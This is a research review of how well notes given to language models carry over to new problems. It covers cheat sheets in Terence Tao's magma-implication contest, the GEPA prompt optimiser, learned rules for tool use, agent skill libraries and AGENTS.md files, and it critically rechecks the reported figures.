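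Most of the problems take more work. One problem in Tao's announcement is whether x * (y * z) = (z * w) * w implies x * (y * x) = (x * y) * z. It doesn't. A counterexample uses the elements 0 to 4, with 1 * 2 = 3, 3 * 1 = 4 and every other product equal to 0. Both sides of the first law then equal 0 for every choice of elements. With x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1, the left side of the second law is 0 and the right side is (1 * 2) * 1 = 3 * 1 = 4. This counterexample takes a minute to check, but nothing in the two equations indicates where to look for it.

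The 22 million problems come from the Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024. The project took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked which of the others each one implies. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report that the project answered all of them. It checked the answers with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

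All these answers would take 22 million bits, about 275 times what a 10-kilobyte sheet can hold, so a sheet has to contain rules that work for many problems.

### Solvers and problem sets

The solvers were the open-weight models GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, by the contestant Saha (2026), reports that they had no tools and could write up to 8,192 tokens per problem. Frontier systems could already settle many of the problems, but Tao objected that they are expensive and reveal little about where their answers come from. Without a cheat sheet, cheap models were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and a good sheet raised that to 55–60%.

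The organisers published practice problems with their answers:

| Set | Problems | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| hard1 | 69 | 24 | 45 |
| hard2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| hard3 | 400 | 195 | 205 |

The organisers picked the hard problems so that the more obvious strategies would work less well on them. Contestants could test their sheets on all four problem sets until entries closed on 20 April. The organisers then scored the sheets on problems they had kept private.

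### Forty versions of a sheet

Manuel Israel Cázares, one of the contestants, published a detailed record in April 2026. Over five weeks, Cázares wrote more than 40 prompts, ranging from empty to 4,878 bytes, and tested them mainly on GPT-OSS.

Without a sheet, GPT-OSS got about 92% of normal problems right, far above Tao's coin-toss figure. On hard problems that figure is roughly right, since GPT-OSS scored 59.75% without a sheet on all 400 problems of hard3. It scored so low because it was too ready to say "true". It recognised 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones.

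Cázares's best sheet raised the score on hard3 to 79.25%. It is 2,252 bytes long, and its first step is to look for laws that only a one-element magma can obey. For example, suppose x = y * z holds for all x, y and z. The right side stays the same when x changes, so all elements must be equal. A magma with one element obeys every law, so a law like this implies all the others. The sheet moves on to a search for counterexamples only if the first step finds no such law.

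Recall rose for both answers, to 95.9% for true implications and 63.4% for false ones, so the sheet did more than shift the solver's guesses toward one answer, at least on hard3. With 400 problems, luck in choosing among forty versions would account for only about five points of the 19.5-point gain. But Cázares had used hard3 to develop the sheets, so the gain doesn't show how well this one works on other problems.

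An earlier sheet, which Cázares wrote with hard1 in mind, scored 78.3% on hard1 but 60.0% on 50 problems from hard2. In hard1, 65.2% of the implications are false, so a solver that always answers "false" would get that score, while hard2 is balanced between true and false. Cázares attributes the drop to a mismatch between the two sets, since the sheet's main rule leans towards "false".

But the different mix of answers explains only about three of the eighteen points lost. On hard1, GPT-OSS with this sheet recognised 66.7% of the true implications and 84.4% of the false ones, which would give a score of 75.6% on a balanced set. The other fifteen points come from lower recall on hard2, where it recognised 50.0% of the true implications and 69.2% of the false ones. The sheet's rules fit hard1 better for both kinds of problem. The hard2 sample had only 50 problems, but 50 from hard3 gave a similar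 score of 64.0%.

Many of the other versions mostly reduced errors on one kind of implication, true or false, while adding errors on the other. One sheet recognised 58.3% of true implications and 84.6% of false ones, and another recognised 79.2% and 65.4%. Cázares merged them to combine their strengths, but the merged sheet scored 70.8% and 76.9%, close to the average of the two. Four sheets that explained more of the mathematics scored between two points above and ten points below the baseline. Each of those tests used only 50 problems, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

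The same sheet could also affect models very differently. One 4,306-byte sheet made Llama answer "false" to every problem. With Cázares's best sheet and a limit of 2,048 tokens, Gemma answered "true" to every problem because it reached the limit before it finished looking for counterexamples. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it got 17 of 20 right.

### Very high scores on one hard set

Cázares also collected scores from the contest's public page, where some contestants had shared their sheets. The organisers had tested thirteen of these sheets with GPT-OSS on both hard2 and hard3. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them in per cent.

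| Contestant and sheet | hard2 | hard3 |
|---|---|---|
| Betka, "98_hard200" | 99.0 | 56.3 |
| Pandey, "hard98_derivate_2" | 97.0 | 55.5 |
| Garg, "bank_lookup_v8" | 83.0 | 70.8 |
| Heath, a decision tree | 80.0 | 59.0 |
| Saha, "Test 8" | 60.0 | 71.0 |
| Woon Siang Yi, "hard3_overfitted" | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| Cázares, best sheet on hard3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Cázares, merged sheet | 41.0 | 65.3 |

Betka's sheet scored 198 out of 200 on hard2. On hard3 it scored 56.3%, the same as GPT-OSS with no sheet in the organisers' tests, so it didn't help there. The sheet could contain rules that happen to separate the 200 hard2 problems, or a coded list of the answers, but which one can't be told from the scores. A coded list would fit, since 10 kilobytes leaves room for about 50 characters per problem.

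Heath's sheet has the solver work out five features of the first equation's shape, such as how many variables it has and how deeply its brackets nest, and then follow a fixed decision tree to an answer. The sheet contains no algebra, but it beat most of the others on hard2. Cázares takes this as evidence that the solvers also recognise patterns in the equations rather than reason about them.

That conclusion goes further than the result supports. A rule based on an equation's shape can be mathematically exact. For example, in the magma where a * b is always a, every expression equals its leftmost letter, so whether a law holds there depends only on the leftmost letter of each side. The evidence against Heath's tree is the drop in its score to 59.0% on hard3, less than three points above the score with no sheet.

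Only Garg's sheet passed 65% on both sets. Cázares concludes that sheets that do better on one kind of problem do worse on others. The thirteen sheets are weak evidence for such a general rule, because their authors chose to share them and several had clearly tuned them to one set. Garg's result also shows that one sheet could do fairly well on both.

### Errors in the official comparison

The largest puzzle in Cázares's record is that the best sheet scored 79.25% when Cázares ran it on hard3 but 55.5% when the organisers did. Cázares says the official test used 20 problems and attributes the 24-point gap to a different selection of problems.

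A test with 20 problems would give only multiples of 5%, which doesn't fit the scores of 56.3%, 65.3% and 55.5%. All thirteen official scores on hard3 are possible with 400 answers (225 out of 400 is 56.25%, for example), and all thirteen on hard2 are possible with 200. These are the sizes of the full public sets. If the organisers ran all 400 hard3 problems, both tests used the same problems, sheet and model, so the selection of problems can't explain the gap.

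The gap between the two scores probably comes from something in the way the model was run. Cázares used a different hosting company from the organisers, but also tried 20 problems with the organisers' host, and the model got 18 or 19 right. If the sheet's real accuracy there were 55.5%, the chance of such a result would be about one in a thousand. The cause remains unclear, and the 79.25% is a poor guide to what another evaluator would find with this sheet.

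The reported gains also don't match the stated baseline. Cázares reports that the merged sheet gained 5.6 points over the official baseline on the official hard3 test and that the best sheet lost 4.3. That baseline is 56.3%, and the sheets scored 65.3% and 55.5%, so the differences should be +9.0 and −0.8 points. The published figures are correct only against 59.75%, the baseline from Cázares's own runs. Against the official baseline, the merged sheet did better than reported, and the best sheet had almost no effect rather than a clearly harmful one.

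Cázares also gives 56.3% as the official baseline for hard2. One run over 200 problems can produce 56.0% or 56.5% but not 56.3%, so this figure may belong to hard3. The reported hard2 losses of 15.3 and 8.3 points depend on that baseline, so it is safer to say that both sheets scored below the 50% that a constant answer would get on that set.

Two mathematical statements in the record are also wrong. The first describes the one-element step as testing whether a variable appears exactly once on one side of the equation. In x = x * y, the letter y appears exactly once, yet the two-element magma where a * b is always a obeys this law. A correct test would require one side to be a single letter that doesn't occur on the other side. If the sheet used the looser wording, solvers who followed it would have answered "true" to some false implications.

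The second is the claim that a search through finite magmas can settle every false implication. Some laws behave differently on infinite sets. For instance, a rule that sends each element of a finite set to a different element of that set must reach every element, but doubling sends each whole number to a different whole number and never reaches 3. Kissas lists 819 implications from the project's data that hold in every finite magma and fail in an infinite one, so a search through finite magmas will never refute them. Every true implication, however, has a finite proof that a long enough search will find. Cázares gets this backwards by citing the undecidability of the true case as a reason for the ceiling on scores. Implications that fail only in infinite magmas are rare among the 22 million, and they hardly affect the experiments.

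### Nine structures a solver can check

Saha designed a sheet around counterexamples that a solver can check. The sheet lists nine magmas, each with a short test for whether a given law holds in it. The solver runs the tests on both laws. If a magma on the list obeys the first law and breaks the second, the solver must name it and answer "false". Otherwise it must answer "true".

One of the nine has the elements 0, 1 and 2, with a * b = a + 1, where 2 + 1 wraps around to 0. The value of an expression is then its leftmost letter plus the number of operations that letter is nested in. In ((x * y) * z) * w there are three, which bring the value back to x, so the law x = ((x * y) * z) * w holds. In (x * y) * z there are only two, so x = (x * y) * z fails. The solver could therefore tell that the first law doesn't imply the second just by counting operations.

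This part of the sheet is task knowledge, because a refutation from the list is correct for any pair of laws, whoever selected them. The instruction to answer "true" otherwise has no such guarantee. Saha calls it the sound default, but an implication can be false even if none of the nine magmas refutes it. How often the default is right depends on how many false implications in the problem set can be refuted only by a magma not on the list.

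Saha's sheet came 85th of 1,061 in the final ranking, with an average accuracy of 57.7% across three solvers and three private sets. The scores also include F1, apparently calculated for the answer "true". On the normal problems, Gemma had an accuracy of 52.0% but an F1 of 13.3%, which shows that it gave the same answer almost every time.

Let a be the accuracy, F the F1 score, and t the share of all problems that are true and that the solver calls true. By the definition of F1,

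F = 2t / (2t + 1 − a), therefore t = F(1 − a) / (2(1 − F)).

For Gemma, t = 0.133 × 0.48 / (2 × 0.867) = 0.037. So 3.7% of the problems were true implications that it got right, and the other 48.3 points of its accuracy came from false ones. If half the implications are true, Gemma recognised about 7% of the true ones and 97% of the false ones, and answered "false" about 95% of the time.

Saha's own figures show that the set is balanced. For GPT-OSS on the same problems, with 77.8% accuracy and an F1 of 81.7%, t comes to 49.6%, so at least that share of the problems must be true. Gemma's result means that at least 48.3% are false. There is almost nothing left over. The same comparison gives a nearly even split for the other two sets, and the formula then yields both recalls for every solver (all figures in per cent):

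| Solver | Set | Accuracy | F1 | Recall, true | Recall, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | normal | 77.8 | 81.7 | 99 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | hard | 74.0 | 79.3 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | extra hard | 49.7 | 66.4 | 99 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | normal | 61.0 | 63.1 | 67 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | hard | 56.5 | 61.6 | 70 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | extra hard | 31.7 | 41.1 | 48 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | normal | 52.0 | 13.3 | 7 | 97 |
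| Gemma 4 31B | hard | 51.0 | 16.5 | 10 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | extra hard | 65.8 | 48.4 | 32 | 100 |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that F1 is for the answer "true". Saha labels it that way in a separate test with a small Qwen model, and the GPT-OSS results make sense only if it has the same meaning there. A solver that follows the sheet perfectly will get every true implication right, because true implications have no counterexamples, but it will get a false one right only if one of the nine magmas refutes it. The GPT-OSS results match this pattern, and the nine magmas seem to refute about half of the false implications in the first two sets and none in the extra-hard set.

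The main finding in Saha's post is that Gemma beat the much larger GPT-OSS by 16 points on the extra-hard problems. Saha suggests that Gemma followed the procedure while GPT-OSS was clever enough to depart from it. The recall figures suggest the opposite. GPT-OSS apparently did follow the procedure, and scored 49.7% because the procedure doesn't help on these problems. Gemma called nearly all the false implications false, although the sheet forbids that answer without a named magma and probably contained no suitable one.

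Saha also attributes Gemma's low F1 on the normal problems to an overly literal reading of the rule about answering "true" when uncertain. That reading would have led Gemma to answer "true" almost every time, but it seems to have answered "false" instead.

F1, one of the two published measures, is a strange choice for this contest. On a balanced set, a sheet containing only the words "always answer true" would score 50% for accuracy and 66.7% for F1. Saha's average F1 was 52.4%, 14 points lower.

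Saha reports no scores without the sheet, so these results don't show how much it helped. It may have hurt GPT-OSS on normal problems. Cázares found that the model recognised about 92% of false implications on the public normal set without a sheet. With Saha's sheet, it recognised 56% on the private normal set. The problems and hosting differed, so this comparison doesn't establish that the sheet caused the drop. But the sheet forbids answering "false" unless one of nine magmas applies, which would stop a model from using other counterexamples it could have found itself.

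Saha's cheat sheet probably did better than Cázares's in one respect. A version called "Test 8", which may not be the one Saha submitted, scored 60.0% on hard2 and 71.0% on hard3. Giving the same answer to every problem would score 50% on either set. When the problems change, the refutations from a list of magmas all stay correct, and only the number of problems they cover changes.

Tao wrote in *Modular Arithmetic Challenge* (June 2026) that the first stage had produced several effective sheets for guessing the answers "to reasonable accuracy". Saha's average of 57.7% on balanced sets was higher than the scores of more than nine tenths of the field, and Saha's 67.2% with GPT-OSS alone ranked 13th on that model's separate leaderboard.

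### Stage 2: no credit without a proof

In the second stage, contestants submitted a Python program of up to 500 kilobytes instead of a cheat sheet. In the main version of the contest, the program had an hour for each problem and could call a language model. A bare "true" or "false" no longer earned credit, because SAIR required every answer to come with a certificate, a piece of Lean code that proved it. For "true", the certificate had to derive the second law from the first. For "false", it had to give a magma and prove that the magma satisfies the first law but not the second. A Lean program accepted or rejected each certificate, with no partial credit.

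The certificate that x * x = x does not imply x * y = y * x can consist of the operation table [[0,0],[1,1]] and a command to check it. In this table, 0 combined with anything is 0, and 1 combined with anything is 1. Lean checks the first law on both elements and then searches for a pair that breaks the second.

Under this rule, most of the tricks from the first stage no longer score points. A program that always answers "false" would get half marks on a balanced set under the old rules, but none under the new ones unless it could produce the counterexamples. A decision tree based on the shape of the equations can still help decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample first, and a wrong choice only wastes time.

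Contestants could still fit their programs to the published problems. Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026), in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, describe a program that failed on twelve problems from the first stage's evaluation sets, all with the same first law. They found a nine-element magma that refutes all twelve implications and stored its table in the program. This is close to writing down the answers, but Lean checks the table afresh each time, so the table can't lead to a wrong answer on a new problem. It can only make the program look more widely capable than it is.

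How many problems the programs solved depended heavily on the kind of problem. The program by Ma and colleagues certified all 1,889 entries in the six public sets and all 200 in a later set that imitated the final test, but none of 100 research-level problems with longer laws. Kissas entered a program that solved 199 of the 200 problems in the official evaluation and tied for sixth place. It solved only 147 of 821 implications from the project that fail in infinite magmas, nearly all of them only there, and it used one infinite magma or its mirror image for all 147. Like some of the sheets, both programs did much worse outside the kind of problem the contest used, but neither reported a wrong answer as right.

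A certificate also can't protect against mistakes made before the search begins. An earlier version of the program by Ma and colleagues scored 0 out of 800 on the first stage's evaluation problems. It crashed on every one because the problems write the operation as an asterisk and the program expected a diamond. After that was fixed, it scored 800 out of 800.

The second stage provides almost no evidence about notes in a prompt, because the best-documented programs hardly needed a language model. Ma and colleagues' program made no calls to a model on the public problems. They tried GPT-OSS on six problems that an early version had left unsolved, but it produced no accepted certificates. When Kissas reran the official set with the optional model in Kissas's program switched off, the program solved the same 199 problems.

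## Do notes carry over to new tasks, datasets and models?

One sheet from the algebra contest scored 99% on one set of hard problems and didn't help the solver at all on another. Trying notes out in a new setting is the most direct way to find out what is in them, and the setting can be new in four ways:

- New items from the same source. A gain here rules out stored answers and lucky selection but not dataset regularities, such as the invented rule that long arguments are usually invalid.
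- A shifted test set. The task is the same, but somebody else collected the items or mixed them differently. The rule about length fails here and the truth-table procedure survives, so this kind of transfer bears most directly on task knowledge. It only works as a test if the shift breaks the pattern that the notes rely on, and two collections can share a quirk.
- A different task. Suppose the solver must now say whether several statements can all be true together. The truth-table procedure needs only a small change, while a rule about conclusions has nothing to apply to. Success shows that the notes contain something broader than the original task. Failure shows little, because correct notes about one task may have no bearing on another.
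- A different solver. If a second model also gains, the notes do more than correct one model's bad habits. But a second model can follow the rule about length as easily as the first, so this kind of transfer can't separate task knowledge from dataset regularities.

### Prompt optimisers on unseen questions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a prompt optimiser that works as follows:

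1. The system runs a few training items with the current prompt.
2. A model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same few items, the system also scores it on a validation set.
4. The next rewrite starts from a prompt that holds the top score on at least one validation item. Drawing on several such prompts keeps the search from polishing a single idea.

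On separate test items from six benchmarks, the prompts with the best validation averages raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3-8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 31 points on HotpotQA, where a system has to search for several facts in turn, but only about 5 on IFBench. The HotpotQA prompt includes instructions for aiming the second search query at whatever the first search missed, which is sound advice for any two-step search. It also includes the sample query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which seems to come from a training question.

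Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, gave GEPA a harder test by using different topics for training and testing. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.4, looks up a question in a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The report scores 0 if its answer is wrong and up to 1 if it is right, depending mainly on whether the cited pages exist, concern the claim and support it. They used 24 questions for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, and no source article appears in more than one set.

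The best prompt raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test questions, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079. A developer who reported the validation gain would therefore have overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6. Two more runs of the whole procedure produced test gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the notes carry over to new topics.

Nearly half of the winning prompt is an answer key, which pairs training questions with their answers and sources. The key could hardly have raised the validation score, because no validation question shares a topic with the training questions. Lumer and colleagues tested the key's effect less directly by running the prompt on the 24 training questions themselves, where they found a gain of 0.090, about the same as on new topics. One likely reason the gain was no larger is that the agent already got 92%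 of those answers right without the key. They conclude that the extra validation gain came from choosing the best of seven prompts on 24 noisily scored questions.

The other half of the prompt contains rules such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it. Without the memorised material, the prompt gained 0.047 on 100 test questions, compared with 0.083 for the full version. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the difference between the two prompts is statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rules alone.

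### Rules for tools the writer never saw

Unseen tools are a harder test than unseen topics because a tool can have its own names and conventions. In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) had models learn rules from failed tool calls. The benchmarks were ToolHop, where a question needs several calls in a row, and BFCL, where the solver must pick the right function and fill in its arguments.

When the solver fails a training question, a model compares the failed transcript with a correct one and writes an if–then rule to prevent the mistake. The system keeps the rule only if the solver then does better on that question. In one case, the solver asked a genealogy tool directly for a medieval prince's "maternal grandfather" and got no data. The resulting rule is to work out family relationships one step at a time, such as finding the mother and then her father. It names no person or specific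 tool, because the instructions for writing rules forbid both.

The system then thins out the rules by minimising a total cost. If the rules fix k of n past failures, the cost in bits is

α × (total length of the rules) − [k log₂(k/n) + (n − k) log₂((n − k)/n)],

where α sets how heavily length counts. With 100 failures, the second part is 72 bits when the rules fix 80 of them and 97 bits when they fix 60. Deleting the rules behind those 20 fixes therefore pays only if it saves more than 25 bits' worth of length. The formula has an odd property, which is that fixing 20 failures also costs 72 bits, so it rewards fixes only when the rules already correct more than half. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimise this part, and say the search never gets there because it starts from a set of rules that performs well.

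The table shows the results for Llama 3.2, a small model, with rules from its own failures.

| Test questions | Number | No rules (%) | With rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, random sample | 70 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| ToolHop, unseen tools | 51 | 35.1 | 43.1 |
| BFCL, random sample | 175 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| BFCL, unseen tools | 143 | 45.0 | 48.5 |

The rules helped with tools that never appeared in training, which is some of the better evidence that notes can hold task knowledge. But the samples are small, and the 8.0-point gain on ToolHop amounts to about four questions. The unseen tools also come from the same benchmarks, so a rule about a benchmark's general conventions would still help. The writer also had correct transcripts to learn from, which is much closer to studying worked solutions than to a model teaching itself.

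Thinning is a prominent part of the method but added little on unseen ToolHop tools, where the rules already gave 7.0 of the 8.0 points before thinning. Asking a model to merge the rules lowered accuracy on the random BFCL sample from 54.8% to 52.1%.

### The same notes with another solver

Gao and colleagues also passed the rules between models. They gave rules from Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o to each other and to two further models, Llama 4 and o1-mini, for twelve transfers across the two benchmarks. Eleven raised accuracy, by between 1.7 and 4.8 points. In the other, GPT-4o's accuracy on ToolHop fell from 58.1% to 57.4% with Llama 3.2's rules. Models sometimes gained more from rules based on their own failures. On BFCL, Llama 3.2 gained 6.5 points from its own rules and 2.3 from GPT-4o's. All of these tests used the random samples, so nobody has shown that the rules still help when a different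 model uses them with unseen tools.

The evidence on prompt optimisers is more mixed. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of what it gained from prompts written for it. More than half of that 9.0-point gain came from HotpotQA, where the advice on search queries would help almost any model. On the AIME mathematics exam, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 10.0 points from prompts written for it and 3.3 from those written for Qwen3-8B.

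*Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports gains that were much less portable. On an algebra test, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.1% with a simple hand-written prompt and 100% with one optimised by GEPA. But a hand-written prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning beat the optimised one with GLM 5 on algebra, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on algebra and science questions. All the scores are multiples of 1/36, so each test apparently had 36 questions, which would make DeepSeek's gain five questions.

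The two findings may not conflict, because another model's notes can easily beat a bare prompt and still lose to a reasonable one. Agrawal and colleagues compared Qwen's prompts with very bare ones, such as an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary. *Beyond the Answer* used a reasonable prompt written by a person as its baseline.

### Skills carried from one job to the next

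When an agent works through many different tasks, its notes from one may help with another. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. It orders the tasks from easy to hard so that later ones can draw on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent receives feedback and may write new skills or revise old ones.

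Compared with starting afresh on every task, working in sequence raised the average score by 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.077 for GPT-4o and 0.058 for Claude Opus 4.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those gains combine several things, since the agent keeps its history and the feedback as well as its skills. Guan and colleagues therefore added a condition with the history and feedback but no skills, and ran it with two of the models in three fields. The averages over the three fields are:

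| Model | Fresh start | History and feedback | History, feedback and own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.466 | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.472 | 0.565 | 0.562 |

So neither model benefited on average from maintaining skills once it could look back at what had happened. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o, so it's unclear whether its skills helped. GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used it less often, and Guan and colleagues think it stored narrow lessons that it should have merged.

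Some of the improvement with history alone probably came from learning answer conventions. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on items that require an exact match rose from 0.321 to 0.857, with or without skills, which seems too large a gain to come only from medical knowledge learned in a hundred tasks.

The averages also combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Skills raised exact-match scores in five of the six comparisons and left the sixth unchanged. On open-ended answers, which a model marks against a list of criteria, the agents did better without skills in five of the six. A written procedure seems to help agents when the output must take a fixed form and hinder them otherwise.

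A full history can't grow forever, though, and retrieving selected parts of it may not be an adequate substitute. In a public comment, *ContinualSkillBench* reports preliminary results in which retrieving past attempts did worse than keeping all of them in the context.

### When the solver must find the right note

*SkillsBench* gives each agent skills that people chose for its task, but outside a benchmark, an agent has to search for skills itself. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and reran 84 *SkillsBench* tasks, giving agents progressively less help. The table shows pass rates in per cent.

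| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated, agent decides what to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without the curated skills | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

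For Claude, a gain of 20 points shrinks to 3, and for the other two models it turns slightly negative. Part of the loss comes from how skills are found and selected rather than from their content. Claude loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of its runs even when they were directly available, and adding irrelevant skills lowered its pass rate to 43.5%. The search also returned only about two thirds of the curated skills in its top five results.

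The next-to-last row comes closest to testing transfer between tasks, because nobody wrote those skills for these tasks. Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of those runs, which may have been good judgement, since the skills helped so little. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills, while weaker ones spend effort following them.

Results were better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks designed without skills in mind. Claude passed 57.7% without skills and 61.4% with skills it had found by searching. The pass rate reached 65.5% when the researchers had Claude rewrite those skills for each task. It first attempted the task, judged the result without access to the tests, and then combined the useful parts of the skills it had found into new ones. In one task about splitting a neural network across several processors, Claude had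 loaded only one of two relevant skills and missed something that only the other covered. The rewritten skill included both parts, and the solution passed.

The rise is 7.8 points, or about seven tasks, and some of it may come from the trial run, which gives the agent information about the task whatever its notes contain. Claude scored 63.3% when the skills were rewritten in advance, without sight of the task. On the *SkillsBench* tasks without curated skills, rewriting for the task didn't help Claude (37.9%, against 38.4% before). Liu and colleagues had another model rate how well the skills found in each setting covered the tasks, and the ratings were lower for these *SkillsBench* tasks than for Terminal-Bench. They describe rewriting as a "multiplier" on the quality of existing skills. This is consistent with the limit on notes written without feedback.

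### Notes about one code repository

Many software teams keep a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their code repository, with instructions for coding agents. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found that 75.9% describe how to run tests and 68.1% describe the code's architecture. Several coding agents have a command that generates the file. Its contents only have to carry over to new tasks in the same repository, which ought to be easy.

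Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents with no context file, a model-written file and, where one existed, the developers' own. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no developer-written files, and 138 new tasks from twelve lesser-known repositories that do. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points on the second. None of these changes is statistically significant, but the difference between model-written and developer-written files is significant (p = 0.038). The size of that difference is less certain, because the introduction gives it as 7% and the results imply 4.4 points. Model-written files also raised the agents' costs by at least 20%.

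The agents followed the files. They used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. Nearly all the files from three of the four models contain an overview of the repository, but these overviews didn't lead the agents to the relevant code in fewer steps. Files from stronger models were no better overall, with scores 2 points higher on one set and 3 points lower on the other.

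A likely explanation is that the writer had no information that the solver lacked. It read a repository that the solver would also read, and got no feedback on whether its advice led to working code. Developers, by contrast, know things that the code doesn't show, such as which checks their colleagues insist on. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that aren't documented elsewhere. Their tasks are all in Python, which models handle well, and a file might help more with an obscure language.

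### Errors that come back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe another problem with notes that agents keep revising, which they call error reproduction. An agent follows a mistaken rule, the transcript records what it did, and a model that later reads the transcript for lessons writes the same mistake down as a new rule. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the transcripts remain. The AppWorld rule to always include an answer could return this way, since any model reading the old runs would see agents doing that.

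The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps transcripts and results but no rules. For each new task, the system finds similar past attempts. It can show them to the agent unchanged, or have a model turn them into action patterns, a plan or a list of warnings. It chooses among these four options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra model calls and a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It discards the guidance after the task.

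Wang and colleagues compared this with other kinds of memory on household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science (ScienceWorld), using three open-weight models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before the final test on held-out tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations, success rates were:

| What the agent keeps | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 |
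| Rules | 49.0 |
| Rules and transcripts | 49.3 |
| Transcripts | 53.5 |
| Transcripts, with temporary guidance | 59.9 |

The paper's title slightly overstates these results. Agents with stored rules beat agents with no memory in all nine combinations, and did worse only when compared with agents that kept transcripts. The most direct test compared discarding the system's guidance with storing it for later. Discarding it scored higher in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, where the model scored 26.7% with stored guidance, slightly below its score with no memory.

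It is much less certain that recycled errors cause these losses. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if success was at least five points lower when agents retrieved it. In most settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves. But a rule that agents retrieve mainly on hard tasks will look harmful even if it is correct, and agents will probably retrieve its descendants on hard tasks too. An old rule can also do harm just by being irrelevant to the new task. In a separate experiment on 30 AppWorld tasks, a model passed 23% without skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The drop from wrong skills was about one task, much smaller than the gain from correct ones.

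### What helps notes carry over

The feedback used to write notes seems to matter more than the strength of the model writing them. RIMRULE's rules came from correct transcripts and worked on new tools, while the repository files were written without feedback and didn't help even when a stronger model wrote them. Those experiments differ in many other ways, so a comparison Lumer and colleagues made within their own system is more informative. When GEPA received separate comments on each aspect of the citations, its prompts gained 0.075 on 120 test questions about new topics. When it received the same assessment as a single number, they lost 0.021. The rewriting model can't tell from a single number that a report was poor because of a dead link, for example, so it has to guess what to fix. Each figure averages only two runs, which is enough to take the direction seriously but not the exact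 size.

It also helps if a program or the solver can check the notes, as with the Game of 24 program and the nine-magma algebra sheet. A general tip can't be checked this way, so a solver can follow it where it is false. But being correct isn't enough to make notes useful. An accurate overview of a repository is easy to check, yet it didn't help agents that could explore the repository themselves.

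Whether a note helps also depends on the solver. A note helps if the solver would otherwise make the mistake it warns about, opens the note at the right moment and can follow it. A correct note can fail because one of these conditions isn't met, so poor results with one new solver are weak evidence that the note is wrong.

### When narrow notes are enough

Developers often don't need their notes to transfer. A team with one codebase wants a file that is accurate for that codebase, and an instruction to use uv can help there even if it doesn't apply to other projects.

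Agrawal and colleagues overfit on purpose when they used GEPA to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. They put the tasks they wanted to solve into the training set. GPT-4o at first produced almost no kernels that ran faster than the standard PyTorch versions, but with GEPA it did so on more than 20% of 35 tasks. Overfitting is harmless here because the goal is a good kernel for each of these tasks, and running a kernel shows whether it is correct and fast. In a similar experiment on an AMD chip, kernels used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average without GEPA and 30.52% with it. A single prompt from the search achieved 26.85% across the tasks, so the search produced advice that was useful for more than one kernel.

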